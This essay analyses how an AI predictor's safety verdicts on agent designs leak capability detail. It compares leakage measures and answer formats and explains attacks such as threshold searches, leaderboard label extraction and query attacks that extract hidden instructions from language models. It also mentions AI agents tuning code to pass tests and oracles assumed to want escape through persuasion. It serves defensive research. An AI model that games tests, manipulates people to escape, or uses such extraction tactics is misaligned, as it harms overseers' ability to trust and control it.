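# Giving a safety verdict without revealing capability detail

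## Why a safety verdict can give away a design

A safety verdict is a judgement of whether a proposed AI system is dangerous, or how dangerous it is. Developers and regulators would like such verdicts before anyone builds the system, and some researchers hope to get them from a predictor, an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and does not itself act. Many of the hardest questions concern AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. A verdict that an agent design is dangerous also reveals that the design probably works, because an agent that barely functions seldom endangers anyone.

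That extra knowledge is capability detail, which is information that helps someone build a more capable agent, including the fact that a design works. A predictor leaks capability detail when its answer changes what the asker can infer about that detail. How much it leaks depends on the answer format, which is the set of answers the predictor may give and the rule for choosing among them.

### Scientist AI and LawZero's safety argument

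The main proposal for such a predictor is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues put forward in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI system must have three properties to pose the risk of escaping human control: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of things it can do to the world. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and its only affordance is giving out probabilities. It consists of a world model, which generates causal theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine, which estimates the probability that a candidate answer to a question is true. The inference machine averages over the theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data well and are short to state.

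The authors expect Scientist AI to speed up research and to serve as a guardrail, a check that blocks another system's harmful actions. They also want it to help people build superintelligent AI more safely, by working out with human scientists whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to design one. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also writes about exploring how this kind of predictor could help design safe agents. A good explanation of how to design such an agent would plainly be capability detail.

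In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit for research on AI that is safe by design (LawZero, 2025). Its formal safety argument followed a year later in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a Predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements and a fixed body of data. Two design choices are meant to keep out hidden goals. The data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain human speech instead of imitating it, and training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

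The authors derive from this that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that score about equally well on the training objective. C is the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot had to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users, and one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. These figures are only an illustration, and the authors concede that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. The theorem is simple algebra, so the case depends mainly on the arguments that both numbers are small.

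Even if those arguments hold, they cover only goals that arise inside the Predictor. The authors put misuse by people out of scope and note that their guarantees do not stop anyone from making the Predictor part of an agentic system. The 2025 paper describes how a user could do this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, having outside software carry out the answers, and feeding the results into the next question. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions among the organisation's current research.

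The safety argument specifies the form of an answer. The Predictor returns a probability with a fixed number of binary digits, and it can attach the chain of statements that led there. Users can also ask whether a probability lies within a given interval. A guardrail replaces the number with "noprediction" if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm by a set factor or more. But Bengio and colleagues do not work out what a reader could learn about a design's capability from a number, an interval or a "noprediction". Their guardrail could cover part of the problem if its designers counted "someone builds a dangerous agent with the help of this answer" as a harm, but it would then have to forecast what each reader will infer. It also treats withholding as the safe default, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need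 separate analysis.

In the safety argument, the Predictor is honest in the sense that its answers depend only on its prior assumptions, the type of model and the data, not on the answers' likely effects. This makes it easier to infer a design from a verdict, because a reader who knows this can reason backwards from the number without wondering whether the Predictor has adjusted it.

### What kind of hazard a verdict is

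The usual vocabulary for this sort of problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, when a well-prepared developer can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea or piece of data that is already known. Bostrom counts this as a hazard because an adversary has countless avenues to search, and any hint about the promising ones shortens the search.

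A predictor's chain of reasoning may contain data, and its advice on how to design an agent conveys ideas. A one-word verdict on a submitted design conveys neither, since the asker already has the design, but it does point them to one candidate among many. A bare verdict can therefore still be harmful, even though it contains no technical content.

### Probability, calibration and the bit

Measuring how strongly a verdict indicates whether a design is capable requires probabilities, which here mean degrees of belief. Someone who gives a design a 20% chance of being capable holds odds of 1 to 4 that it is. To update those odds on new evidence, they multiply them by the probability of seeing that evidence if the design is capable, divided by the probability of seeing it if the design is not. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

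A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, 30% of the designs it rates 30% likely to be dangerous should turn out dangerous. Calibration alone doesn't determine how useful a predictor is or how much it leaks. If 14% of all designs are dangerous, a predictor that gives 14% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless to a developer and leaks nothing about any particular design. A predictor that gives only 0% or 100% and is always right is also calibrated, and it leaks a good deal.

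The usual unit of information is the bit, the amount in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities an answer can distinguish. A probability written with seven binary digits can take 128 values, slightly finer than whole percentages. Bits also measure how improbable something is. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that a theory needing 10 extra bits to state starts out 1,024 (2^10) times less probable. A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit on average, and the information it gives about capability (the mutual information between verdict and capability) cannot exceed what the verdict carries. One bit can still matter a great deal to someone with a single decision to make.

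### A worked example

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a design has a 0.2 probability of being capable, and that its probability of being dangerous is 0.5 if it is capable and 0.05 if it is not. The asker knows all three probabilities. In the first version of this example, the predictor knows for certain whether the design is dangerous and answers "dangerous" or "safe".

It helps to picture 100 such designs.

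| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Not capable | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Ten of the 14 dangerous designs are capable, and 10 of the 86 safe ones. In probabilities:

- After "dangerous": (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71
- After "safe": (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.86 ≈ 0.12

A verdict of "dangerous" raises the asker's belief that the design is capable from 20% to 71%, and a verdict of "safe" lowers it to 12%. An asker who wants capability and does not care about safety can therefore use warnings meant to stop construction to choose what to build. Without verdicts, this person builds five designs on average for each capable one. Building only the designs that the predictor calls dangerous reduces that average to 1.4, and every capable agent that results is dangerous.

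A "dangerous" verdict reveals something about capability because a capable design is ten times as likely as an incapable one to receive it (0.5 versus 0.05). The verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the design is capable by ten, from 1 to 4 up to 10 to 4. If capable and incapable designs were dangerous equally often, the verdict would be just as accurate about danger but would reveal nothing about capability. The asker's initial estimate also matters, because the verdict raises a low estimate by a larger factor than a high one. Someone who gave the design a 1% chance of being capable would move to about 9%, while someone already 90% sure would move to about 99%.

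Real predictors will seldom know the truth, so the second version makes the predictor uncertain. It assigns probability c to the design's being capable, and knows nothing about the danger beyond what capability implies. Its probability of danger, p, is then an average of the two rates:

p = 0.5 × c + 0.05 × (1 − c) = 0.05 + 0.45c

Because p is computed only from c, an asker who knows the two rates and is given an exact p can solve for c exactly, using c = (p − 0.05) / 0.45. An answer of 14% danger means c = 0.2, which is what the asker already believed. An answer of 32% means c = 0.6, and 50%, the highest answer possible, means the predictor is certain that the design is capable. So although "50% dangerous" sounds noncommittal, the asker learns more about capability from it in the second version than from a flat "dangerous" in the first, where the asker's belief reached only 71%.

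The accuracy of the inference depends on how well the asker knows the rates. If the asker knows only that between 40% and 60% of capable designs are dangerous, an answer of 32% puts c anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.77. Even the low end is more than twice the asker's initial estimate of 20%. This uncertainty also doesn't offer lasting protection, because an asker could narrow the range by submitting designs whose capability is already known and observing the answers.

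### Who asks, and what forms an answer can take

People use the same safety verdict for different purposes. A careful developer wants to know whether to go ahead, and may have tested the design enough that the verdict reveals little new about its capability. A rival may submit hundreds of half-formed designs to find the few worth building. A regulator needs a verdict on someone else's design but not the capability detail, and may have to publish the decision where rivals will read it. The predictor receives only the question, which may not show who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma (2025)* discusses this problem for language models, using the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. It proposes that only verified users should get answers that could serve both good and harmful ends. Verification would help keep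 the rival out, but it does less to stop rivals learning from a verdict that an honest regulator passes on, so the form of the verdict matters even when the asker is trustworthy.

The simplest verdict is the yes/no answer of the first version. A predictor could instead place the design in a risk category such as low, medium or high, or give a probability rounded to, say, the nearest ten per cent. It could compare two designs and name the more dangerous one without rating either. It could give a conditional answer, for example that the design is safe provided it has no access to the internet. It could also refuse to answer, or prove that the verdict is correct while keeping the grounds for it hidden. Each option withholds some information that the exact probability would reveal, so the careful developer also learns less.

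## Measuring what an answer reveals

Comparing answer formats requires a measure of how much each one reveals. Information theory offers several, and they all treat the format as a channel, a table of how likely each answer is for each possible state of the protected fact. In the example of the 100 designs, the protected fact is whether a design is capable. If it is, each verdict has a probability of 0.5. If it is not, the probability is 0.05 for "dangerous" and 0.95 for "safe". The channel does not include the asker's earlier beliefs, so the same channel can leak different amounts to different people.

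### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who learns that a statement with probability p is true gains log2(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average gain over all the possibilities, weighted by probability. An asker who gives a design a 20% chance of being capable would gain 2.32 bits from learning that it is capable and 0.32 bits from learning that it is not. The entropy is therefore 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. It would be highest, at 1 bit, for an asker who thought the two answers equally likely.

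Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer lowers the entropy. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the idea as a slogan: "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty". For the truthful yes/no verdict, the sum goes like this:

- After "dangerous" (14% of designs), the asker's belief is 71% and the entropy is 0.863 bits.
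- After "safe" (86% of designs), the belief is 12% and the entropy is 0.519 bits.
- The average remaining uncertainty is 0.14 × 0.863 + 0.86 × 0.519 = 0.567 bits.
- The verdict has leaked 0.722 − 0.567 = 0.155 bits.

The verdict removes, on average, about a fifth of the asker's uncertainty about capability and all of their uncertainty about danger, which was 0.584 bits.

In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) proved that mutual information limits what an adversary can gain by inference, whatever the adversary is trying to do, provided that the loss from a bad inference never exceeds some amount L. The average gain is at most 2√2 × L × √I, where I is the mutual information in natural-logarithm units. The square root makes this a weak guarantee unless the leakage is tiny. At 0.155 bits the limit is 93% of L, which rules out almost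 nothing, while at a thousandth of a bit it is about 7%.

### What the average hides

A "dangerous" answer raises the entropy from 0.72 bits to 0.86, because a belief of 71% is closer to even odds than a belief of 20%. By this measure the asker has become less certain, despite having learned a great deal. The average reduction in entropy is positive only because the more common answer, "safe", lowers the entropy. Someone who sees only the average of 0.155 bits is therefore unlikely to guess that "dangerous", which is one answer in seven, more than triples the asker's belief that the design works.

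*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) measures each answer separately. An answer's leakage is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any state of the protected fact, expressed in bits. "Dangerous" raises the probability of "capable" from 0.20 to 0.714, a factor of 3.57, or 1.84 bits. "Safe" raises the probability of "not capable" from 0.80 to 0.884, or 0.14 bits. By building only "dangerous" designs, the rival needs 1.4 builds per capable agent instead of 5, a reduction by the same factor of 3.57.

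If leakage is measured for each answer, a designer can require that no answer leaks more than a set amount, or that only a small share of answers do. Averages are easier to defend when the revealing event is very rare and the attacker cannot make it more common. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) assume a system designer who tolerates such events, with leaks such as the timing of keystrokes on a network in mind. Averages are harder to defend for a predictor, because an asker can keep submitting designs until one comes back "dangerous". In the example, this takes about seven submissions on average.

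### One best guess

Smith also objects to mutual information because it can rank a disastrous leak below a harmless one. In one example, a secret number has 64 random bits. One program prints the whole number if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. Another program always prints the last nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. Yet an adversary who sees the first program's output can name the secret at least one time in eight, while the second program leaves 55 bits unknown, so the chance of guessing the secret is 1 in 2^55.

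Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, starts from the probability that a single best guess is right. In the running example, the best guess without a verdict is "not capable", which is right 80% of the time. With a verdict, the asker guesses "capable" after "dangerous" and "not capable" after "safe". The first guess is right for 10 of the 100 designs and the second for 76, so the success rate rises to 86%. The leakage is log2(0.86 / 0.80), or 0.10 bits.

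Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when a verdict gives the asker useful information. For the asker whose estimate that the design is capable rises from 1% to about 9% after a "dangerous" verdict, "not capable" is still the best guess after either verdict. The success rate therefore stays at 99%, and the measured leakage is zero.

Smith also warns against relying on any single number. A program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight has almost the same min-entropy leakage as one that always narrows it to eight candidates. An attacker with several tries would prefer the program that always leaves eight candidates. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the attacker might prefer the program that occasionally reveals everything, because its output shows when a guess is certain to be right.

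### Counting only the harmful conclusion

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage both count what the asker learns in either direction. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) propose a one-sided measure for language models that counts only changes in belief in the protected conclusion. They designed it to account for inferential adversaries, who piece together protected knowledge from answers that are each permitted. The usual safety tests check whether a model has produced a forbidden output, so they miss these adversaries. In their experiments, permitted sub-questions yielded more protected knowledge than attempts to force a forbidden answer.

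For a single answer, the measure is the adversary's final belief in the protected conclusion, multiplied by the logarithm of the final belief over the initial one. The logarithm alone would score a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Weighting by the final belief gives the second rise a higher score because it leaves the adversary fairly sure of the conclusion. The designer averages the measure over the answers to get an expected value. In the running example, the protected conclusion is "this design is capable". "Dangerous" verdicts add about 0.18 bits to the average, and "safe" verdicts subtract about 0.08 because they lower the adversary's belief in that conclusion. The total is 0.105 bits. The other 0.05 bits of the mutual information concern the conclusion "not capable".

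The choice between these measures matters more when capable designs are rare. The table shows how many bits the same yes/no verdict leaks to two askers with different initial beliefs.

| Measure | Asker starts at 20% | Asker starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.155 | 0.012 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.10 | 0 |
| One-sided measure | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| Pointwise leakage of "dangerous" | 1.84 | 3.20 |

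Mutual information suits a long series of answers, where averages determine how much information accumulates. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that it fits poorly when the adversary sees only one or a few outputs. Min-entropy leakage suits an adversary who gets one guess at a secret, such as which of eight components makes a design work. The one-sided measure is right when only one conclusion does harm. That is a reasonable assumption for a weapon recipe but less so for agent designs, because a rival with hundreds of candidates also saves money by learning which ones to drop. When a rival is searching mostly poor designs for a good one, the last row matters most, even though the first three look reassuring.

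### A cap from the number of options

All these figures depend on probabilities that a designer may not know, but a cruder limit depends only on the number of possible answers. If the predictor picks one of k answers, it leaks at most log2(k) bits on average. A yes/no format can leak up to 1 bit, three risk categories 1.58 bits, a probability rounded to the nearest ten per cent (11 values) 3.46 bits, and a probability with seven binary digits 7 bits. A refusal counts as an answer, so a yes/no predictor that sometimes refuses has three possible answers.

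The cap follows from the formula for what Issa and colleagues call maximal leakage. This is the logarithm of a sum over the possible answers, where each answer contributes the highest probability that any state of the protected fact gives it. In the running example, the sum is 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45, which gives 0.54 bits. Since no probability exceeds 1, the sum over k answers cannot exceed k. Issa and colleagues' proof implies that the verdict in this example multiplies an adversary's average chance of guessing any feature of the protected fact by at most 1.45. The same limit holds if the adversary gets several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or chooses what to guess after seeing the verdict. An asker who starts at even odds reaches the limit, going from 50% to 72.5%.

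The cap applies to averages, and a single rare answer can exceed it. The answer "dangerous" leaked 1.84 bits in the pointwise sense, although the cap for a two-answer format is 1 bit. The average leakage can also be far below the cap. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) describes a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. The program also has two possible answers, but it leaks only about 3.5 × 10^−18 bits on average because the answer is almost always "wrong".

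How much the answers reveal depends heavily on which questions the asker may choose. Smith compares password checks with questions of the form "is the secret larger than this number?". Both formats are yes/no and have the same cap, but ten password checks can sort the possible secrets into at most 11 groups, while ten well-chosen questions about size can sort them into 1,024. An asker who can change one component of a design at a time and request a new verdict after each change may be closer to the case of questions about size.

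### How many questions an asker needs

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, state that an attacker who accepts an error probability of ε needs at least log2(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the average number of bits each answer leaks about the target. Doubling the leakage therefore halves the minimum number of queries. For an error of 1%, log2(1/ε) is 6.64, so at 0.155 bits per answer the minimum would be 43 queries.

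In this general form the bound is wrong for small secrets. If the secret is a single yes/no fact with even odds and the predictor states it, one query reveals it without error, but the formula requires seven. A yes/no secret contains at most one bit, so the attacker never has to collect 6.64 bits. The paper also has a version for a secret with K possible values, which requires at least ((1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1) / I queries. That version is sound, and for large K it implies the simpler formula.

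Suppose a working agent depends on 100 independent yes/no design choices, all equally uncertain to the asker. Then log2(K) is 100, and an asker who wants to get every choice right with 99% probability must collect at least 98 bits. A yes/no verdict leaks at most 1 bit, so the asker needs at least 98 verdicts. If each verdict leaked only 0.155 bits, the asker would need at least 633. If the answers were instead probabilities with seven binary digits, each could leak up to 7 bits, and the minimum would fall to 14. A real asker might need many more answers than these minimums.

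Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship between leakage and the number of queries an attack needs on seven language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. The attacks aimed to extract hidden instructions, elicit harmful output, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. When only the answer text was visible, attacks needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Showing the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text cut this to about a hundred, and showing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For attackers who adapted each query to earlier responses, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to leakage. Attackers who did not adapt needed far more queries and gained little from the extra information.

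The absolute numbers are specific to those models and attacks, and none of the experiments concerned agent designs. Probabilities for pieces of text also differ from a predictor's probability that a design is dangerous. The result about visible reasoning is the most relevant here, because Bengio and colleagues' Predictor can attach the chain of statements that led to its answer. If a designer rounds the probability but publishes the chain, the chain may reveal more than the unrounded probability would have.

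### The privacy funnel

A developer who needs a safety verdict wants an answer that is useful but leaks little. Makhdoumi and colleagues gave this design problem its usual form, the privacy funnel, in which a released answer carries information about both a useful fact and a private fact correlated with it. For a safety verdict, the useful fact is danger and the private fact is capability. The designer sets a minimum for the information about the useful fact and looks for the answer format that leaks least about the private one. Equivalently, the designer can fix the leakage and keep as much useful information as possible. In their setting the recipient is both a legitimate user and a potential adversary, as is someone who asks a predictor for a verdict.

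The funnel is a non-convex optimisation problem, so a method that keeps making small improvements can get stuck at a format that is not the best. Makhdoumi and colleagues propose such a method. It starts from full disclosure and repeatedly merges two answers into one, each time choosing the merger that cuts leakage most while keeping the required amount of useful information.

The information the predictor has also matters. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) distinguishes a releaser with access to only the useful fact from one with access to the private fact as well. In the running example, a predictor that had only the fact of whether the design was dangerous would leak unless its answers had nothing to do with danger. A predictor that also has the fact of whether the design is capable can reveal something about danger without leaking. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect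 Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) gives a formula for the most that an answer can reveal while leaking nothing about a two-valued secret. This maximum is the entropy of the useful fact minus the product of the secret's entropy and the difference the secret makes to the probability of the useful fact. Here the danger rates differ by 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the maximum is 0.584 − 0.45 × 0.722 = 0.26 bits about danger.

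A format with three answers reaches this maximum. For the 100 designs, it works out as follows.

| | "Dangerous" | "Safe" | "Dangerous if capable, otherwise safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and dangerous | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Capable and safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Not capable but dangerous | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Not capable and safe | 0 | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Total | 5 | 50 | 45 | 100 |

Every answer is true. Where two answers would be true, the predictor selects one at random, at the rates in the table. Exactly 20% of the designs in each column are capable, so no answer changes the asker's belief about capability. The same holds for any other initial belief. A developer who has already established that the design is capable can always work out the full verdict by combining that knowledge with the answer. A developer who has not done so loses a lot of information, since only 5 of the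 14 dangerous designs receive a plain "dangerous". For this developer, removing 0.155 bits of leakage also removes 0.325 bits of information about danger.

The predictor must have both facts, and its danger rates must be right for everyone who reads the answer, because someone with other evidence about the danger could still infer something about capability. The predictor must also make its random choice once for each design and keep to it. Otherwise an asker could submit a design repeatedly and, after receiving both "dangerous" and the conditional answer, conclude that the design is capable. The format protects only the one fact it was built for. Ideally, an answer would leak nothing and still carry all the information about danger that capability does not already imply, which would be 0.43 bits in the example. With more possible secrets, it becomes hard to determine whether such an answer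 exists. Coban and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

Glukhov and colleagues proved that such a trade-off applies to every mechanism that limits leakage to inferential adversaries, including one that returns blank answers at random. An honest user can still learn a lot if the protected fact does not settle what the user wants to know, or if the answers mostly strengthen harmless conclusions.

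### Finding a leak and ruling one out

Once a predictor is running, someone has to check that it leaks no more than intended. A single question that draws out a protected fact is enough to show a leak, and anyone can confirm it by asking again under the same conditions. Showing that there is no leak requires ruling one out for every possible question. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, made this difference precise for language models whose output is fixed by the prompt. Checking a supplied example of a leak is quick, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so the search can be slow. Certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete, and most computer scientists expect that for problems of this kind, some true guarantees have no short proof.

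Their experiments show how easily a partial check can miss a leak. They planted fictitious secrets in language models and tested 48 combinations of model and secret on a complete set of 4,096 prompts each. Thirty of the 48 leaked. An auditor who tried 256 random prompts on each of those thirty would have missed every leak in about 41% of them. In 13 of the thirty, seven or fewer prompts revealed the secret. If only one prompt reveals it, an auditor must try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding that prompt. Even the result of the complete check depended on how the model was run. One combination leaked when the model processed prompts in batches of eight but not when it processed them one at a time.

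These tests had a clear criterion, which was whether the secret appeared in the output. An auditor looking for capability detail has a harder job, because they must judge what a reader could infer, and there are far more than 4,096 possible questions. Feng and Stiller also note that some systems allow a guarantee without a search, for example when a trusted filter replaces every output that fails the test with a safe one. A short list of permitted answers also avoids the need for a search. Its log2(k) cap holds for every possible question, as long as nothing but the answer leaves the predictor.

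## Yes/no verdicts and coarse risk categories

When the predictor is uncertain about a design, each possible answer, such as "safe" or "medium risk", covers a range of probabilities, and thresholds separate the ranges. A yes/no verdict has one threshold, and a five-category scheme has four.

In the second version of the running example, p = 0.05 + 0.45c, so every threshold on p, the probability of danger, is also a threshold on c, the probability that the design is capable. A predictor that answers "dangerous" whenever p exceeds 0.3 does so exactly when c exceeds 0.56, so the verdict reveals whether the predictor expects the design to work. Five categories narrow c further:

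| Category | Probability of danger | Probability that the design is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Low | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Medium | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| High | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.56 to 0.78 |
| Very high | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.78 to 1 |

Lowering a threshold makes the predictor warn about more designs, but each warning reveals less about c. With a single threshold at 0.4, a warning would mean that c is above 0.78. With the threshold at 0.1, the predictor would warn about many more designs, but a warning would mean only that c is above 0.11.

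A single threshold is enough for some developers. Someone who will build any design whose probability of danger is below 0.3, and no others, does not need the exact probability. A developer with a stricter limit, or one who wants to weigh danger against benefit, needs more information.

An answer chosen from k categories leaks at most log2(k) bits on average, so an answer from five categories leaks at most 2.3 bits, and twenty such answers leak at most 46. The asker who needed 98 bits to settle 100 design choices would need at least 43 of these answers.

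### Searching for a threshold

An asker who chooses questions well can get close to the cap. Suppose a design has one adjustable setting, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the danger rises with it. Somewhere on the scale the verdict changes from "safe" to "dangerous". The asker first submits the design with the setting at 0.5, then at 0.75 if the answer is "safe" or 0.25 if it is "dangerous". Each answer halves the range in which the change can lie, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of the scale. If the threshold is p = 0.3, this locates the setting at which the predicted probability that the design works reaches 0.3. For a design with ten settings, the asker can run the same search on each one, holding the others fixed, with 100 answers.

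The search is even easier if the asker can choose the threshold. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor lets users ask whether a probability lies within a given interval, and seven such questions are enough to recover a probability with seven binary digits.

A fixed threshold doesn't prevent this if the predictor accepts arbitrary statements. Suppose the predictor has called a design "dangerous", with the threshold at 0.3. The asker then submits the statement "this design is dangerous, and a random number between 0 and 1 will fall below x" with different values of x. The statement has probability x × p, so if the answer changes at x = 0.75, p must be 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4, and c is therefore 0.78. The predictor would have to accept only designs to prevent this.

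The predictor could also recognise near-identical designs and repeat its earlier verdict. But a small change, such as giving an agent internet access, can greatly affect its safety, so a careful developer would want a new verdict.

### Lessons from competition leaderboards

Organisers of machine-learning competitions have long faced a similar problem. Contestants guess the hidden labels of a set of test examples, and each score shown on the leaderboard reveals something about those labels.

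*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) showed how much precise scores can reveal. Kaggle contestants had to sort cervical scans into three types. They were scored by log-loss, which averages a penalty for each scan based on the probability the contestant gave to the correct label. Whitehill chose the probabilities for six scans at a time so that each of their 729 possible labellings would produce a different score, and worked out the labels from the score. After 98 rounds Whitehill had all 512 labels and ranked fourth of 848 contestants, without training a classifier. A limit of five submissions a day did not prevent the attack.

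The 512 labels contain up to 811 bits of information, so each score revealed about eight bits. If the leaderboard had returned one of five categories instead, an attacker would have needed at least 350 rounds to be sure of recovering every label. With yes/no answers, the attacker would have needed at least 812.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) had already proposed a leaderboard that reveals much less. It compares each submission's error rate on the hidden labels with the best rate shown so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin, η, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the previous best rate again.

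They proved that the displayed error rate stays close to the best submission's error rate on fresh data, however the contestant chooses the submissions. With k submissions, n hidden labels and a suitable margin, the gap is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, which rounded scores to five decimal places, the gap could grow as √(k/n).

The proof works by counting bits. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the score can improve by η only about 1/η times. The times and values of those improvements determine everything the contestant has seen, and recording them takes at most (1/η + 2) × log2(4k/η) bits. For a margin η of 0.1 and k = 1,000 submissions, that is about 183 bits, while a thousand scores rounded to the nearest tenth could carry 3,459 bits.

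Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder against an attacker who submits random guesses, keeps the ones that score well and combines them by majority vote. Kaggle's format greatly overstated the quality of the combined submission, while the Ladder overstated it only slightly. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a past contest, the ranking barely changed.

For safety verdicts, the Ladder helps with only part of the problem. It would slow the search for a threshold, because once the leaderboard shows an improvement, going back to a worse setting gives no new information. If there is only one improvement to find, ten answers narrow the setting to one of 11 ranges instead of one of 1,024. But the Ladder protects the hidden labels while revealing which submission is best, which is what a rival looking for a working agent wants to know. It also shows the best result so far,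 so a developer who submitted a safe design and then a more dangerous variant would see the earlier, reassuring result again.

### Later work on coarse feedback

Since Blum and Hardt and Whitehill published their results about a decade ago, researchers have found limits to what coarse feedback protects. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. An asker could likewise restore the fast search for a threshold by using a new account for each question.

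*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that rank submissions on several criteria, with weights that users choose. Many more submissions can then rank first under some weighting, and each first-place result reveals some information. The number of test examples needed for accurate results grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k, even if the leaderboard names only the winner. The growth is much slower if users can compare submissions on only one criterion at a time, which is closer to a safety report with separate ratings for risks such as biological and cyber.

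Coarse answers may also do little to slow a skilled searcher. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Some agents received a full score for each attempt, while others learned only whether it beat the previous best. On data that neither group had seen, the agents with yes/no feedback did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between approaches that differed enough for a yes/no answer to show which was better. Coarse feedback would probably hinder a rival more than it did these agents, because a safety verdict is only indirect evidence of capability.

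The same experiments show that a good design can be conveyed with very little information. One agent's recipe for training a language model included about 30 non-standard choices. Bertran and colleagues had another AI model compress the recipe to 16 tokens (words or word fragments), and new agents given only those tokens and the training data matched the original result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 16 tokens carry at most 266 bits. Twenty answers, each chosen from five categories, could carry about as much information as three tokens, and 115 such answers could carry as much as all 16.

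Verdicts can also become less reliable when a developer requests them repeatedly. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three AI models tried to speed up programs for graphics chips, and the search kept a new version only if it beat the previous best on a set of test configurations. Of 53 improvements, 16 did not carry over to a configuration outside that set, mostly because the models had tuned the programs to the tests. One program ran eight times faster on the tests and 10% slower elsewhere. The models received detailed feedback, but Gallego also proved that one-bit comparisons are enough to inflate a score if a program can detect which test it is running on. The proof assumes a fixed set of tests, which a predictor may not have. Still, a developer who keeps adjusting a design until the verdict is "safe" may end up with one that exploits the predictor's mistakes.

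### Oracles with a preset list of answers

Some AI safety researchers have proposed restricting answers for a different reason, which is to prevent an AI system from using them to escape human control. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, meaning an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle wants to escape and that some message would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a preset list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, in the extreme case "yes" and "no".

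Restricting an oracle to choosing from a list limits manipulation, but it was not meant to limit leakage. One of the proposal's examples is to ask which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. An oracle that can only name a project has little scope to manipulate anyone, but if the projects are agent designs, the name reveals capability detail.

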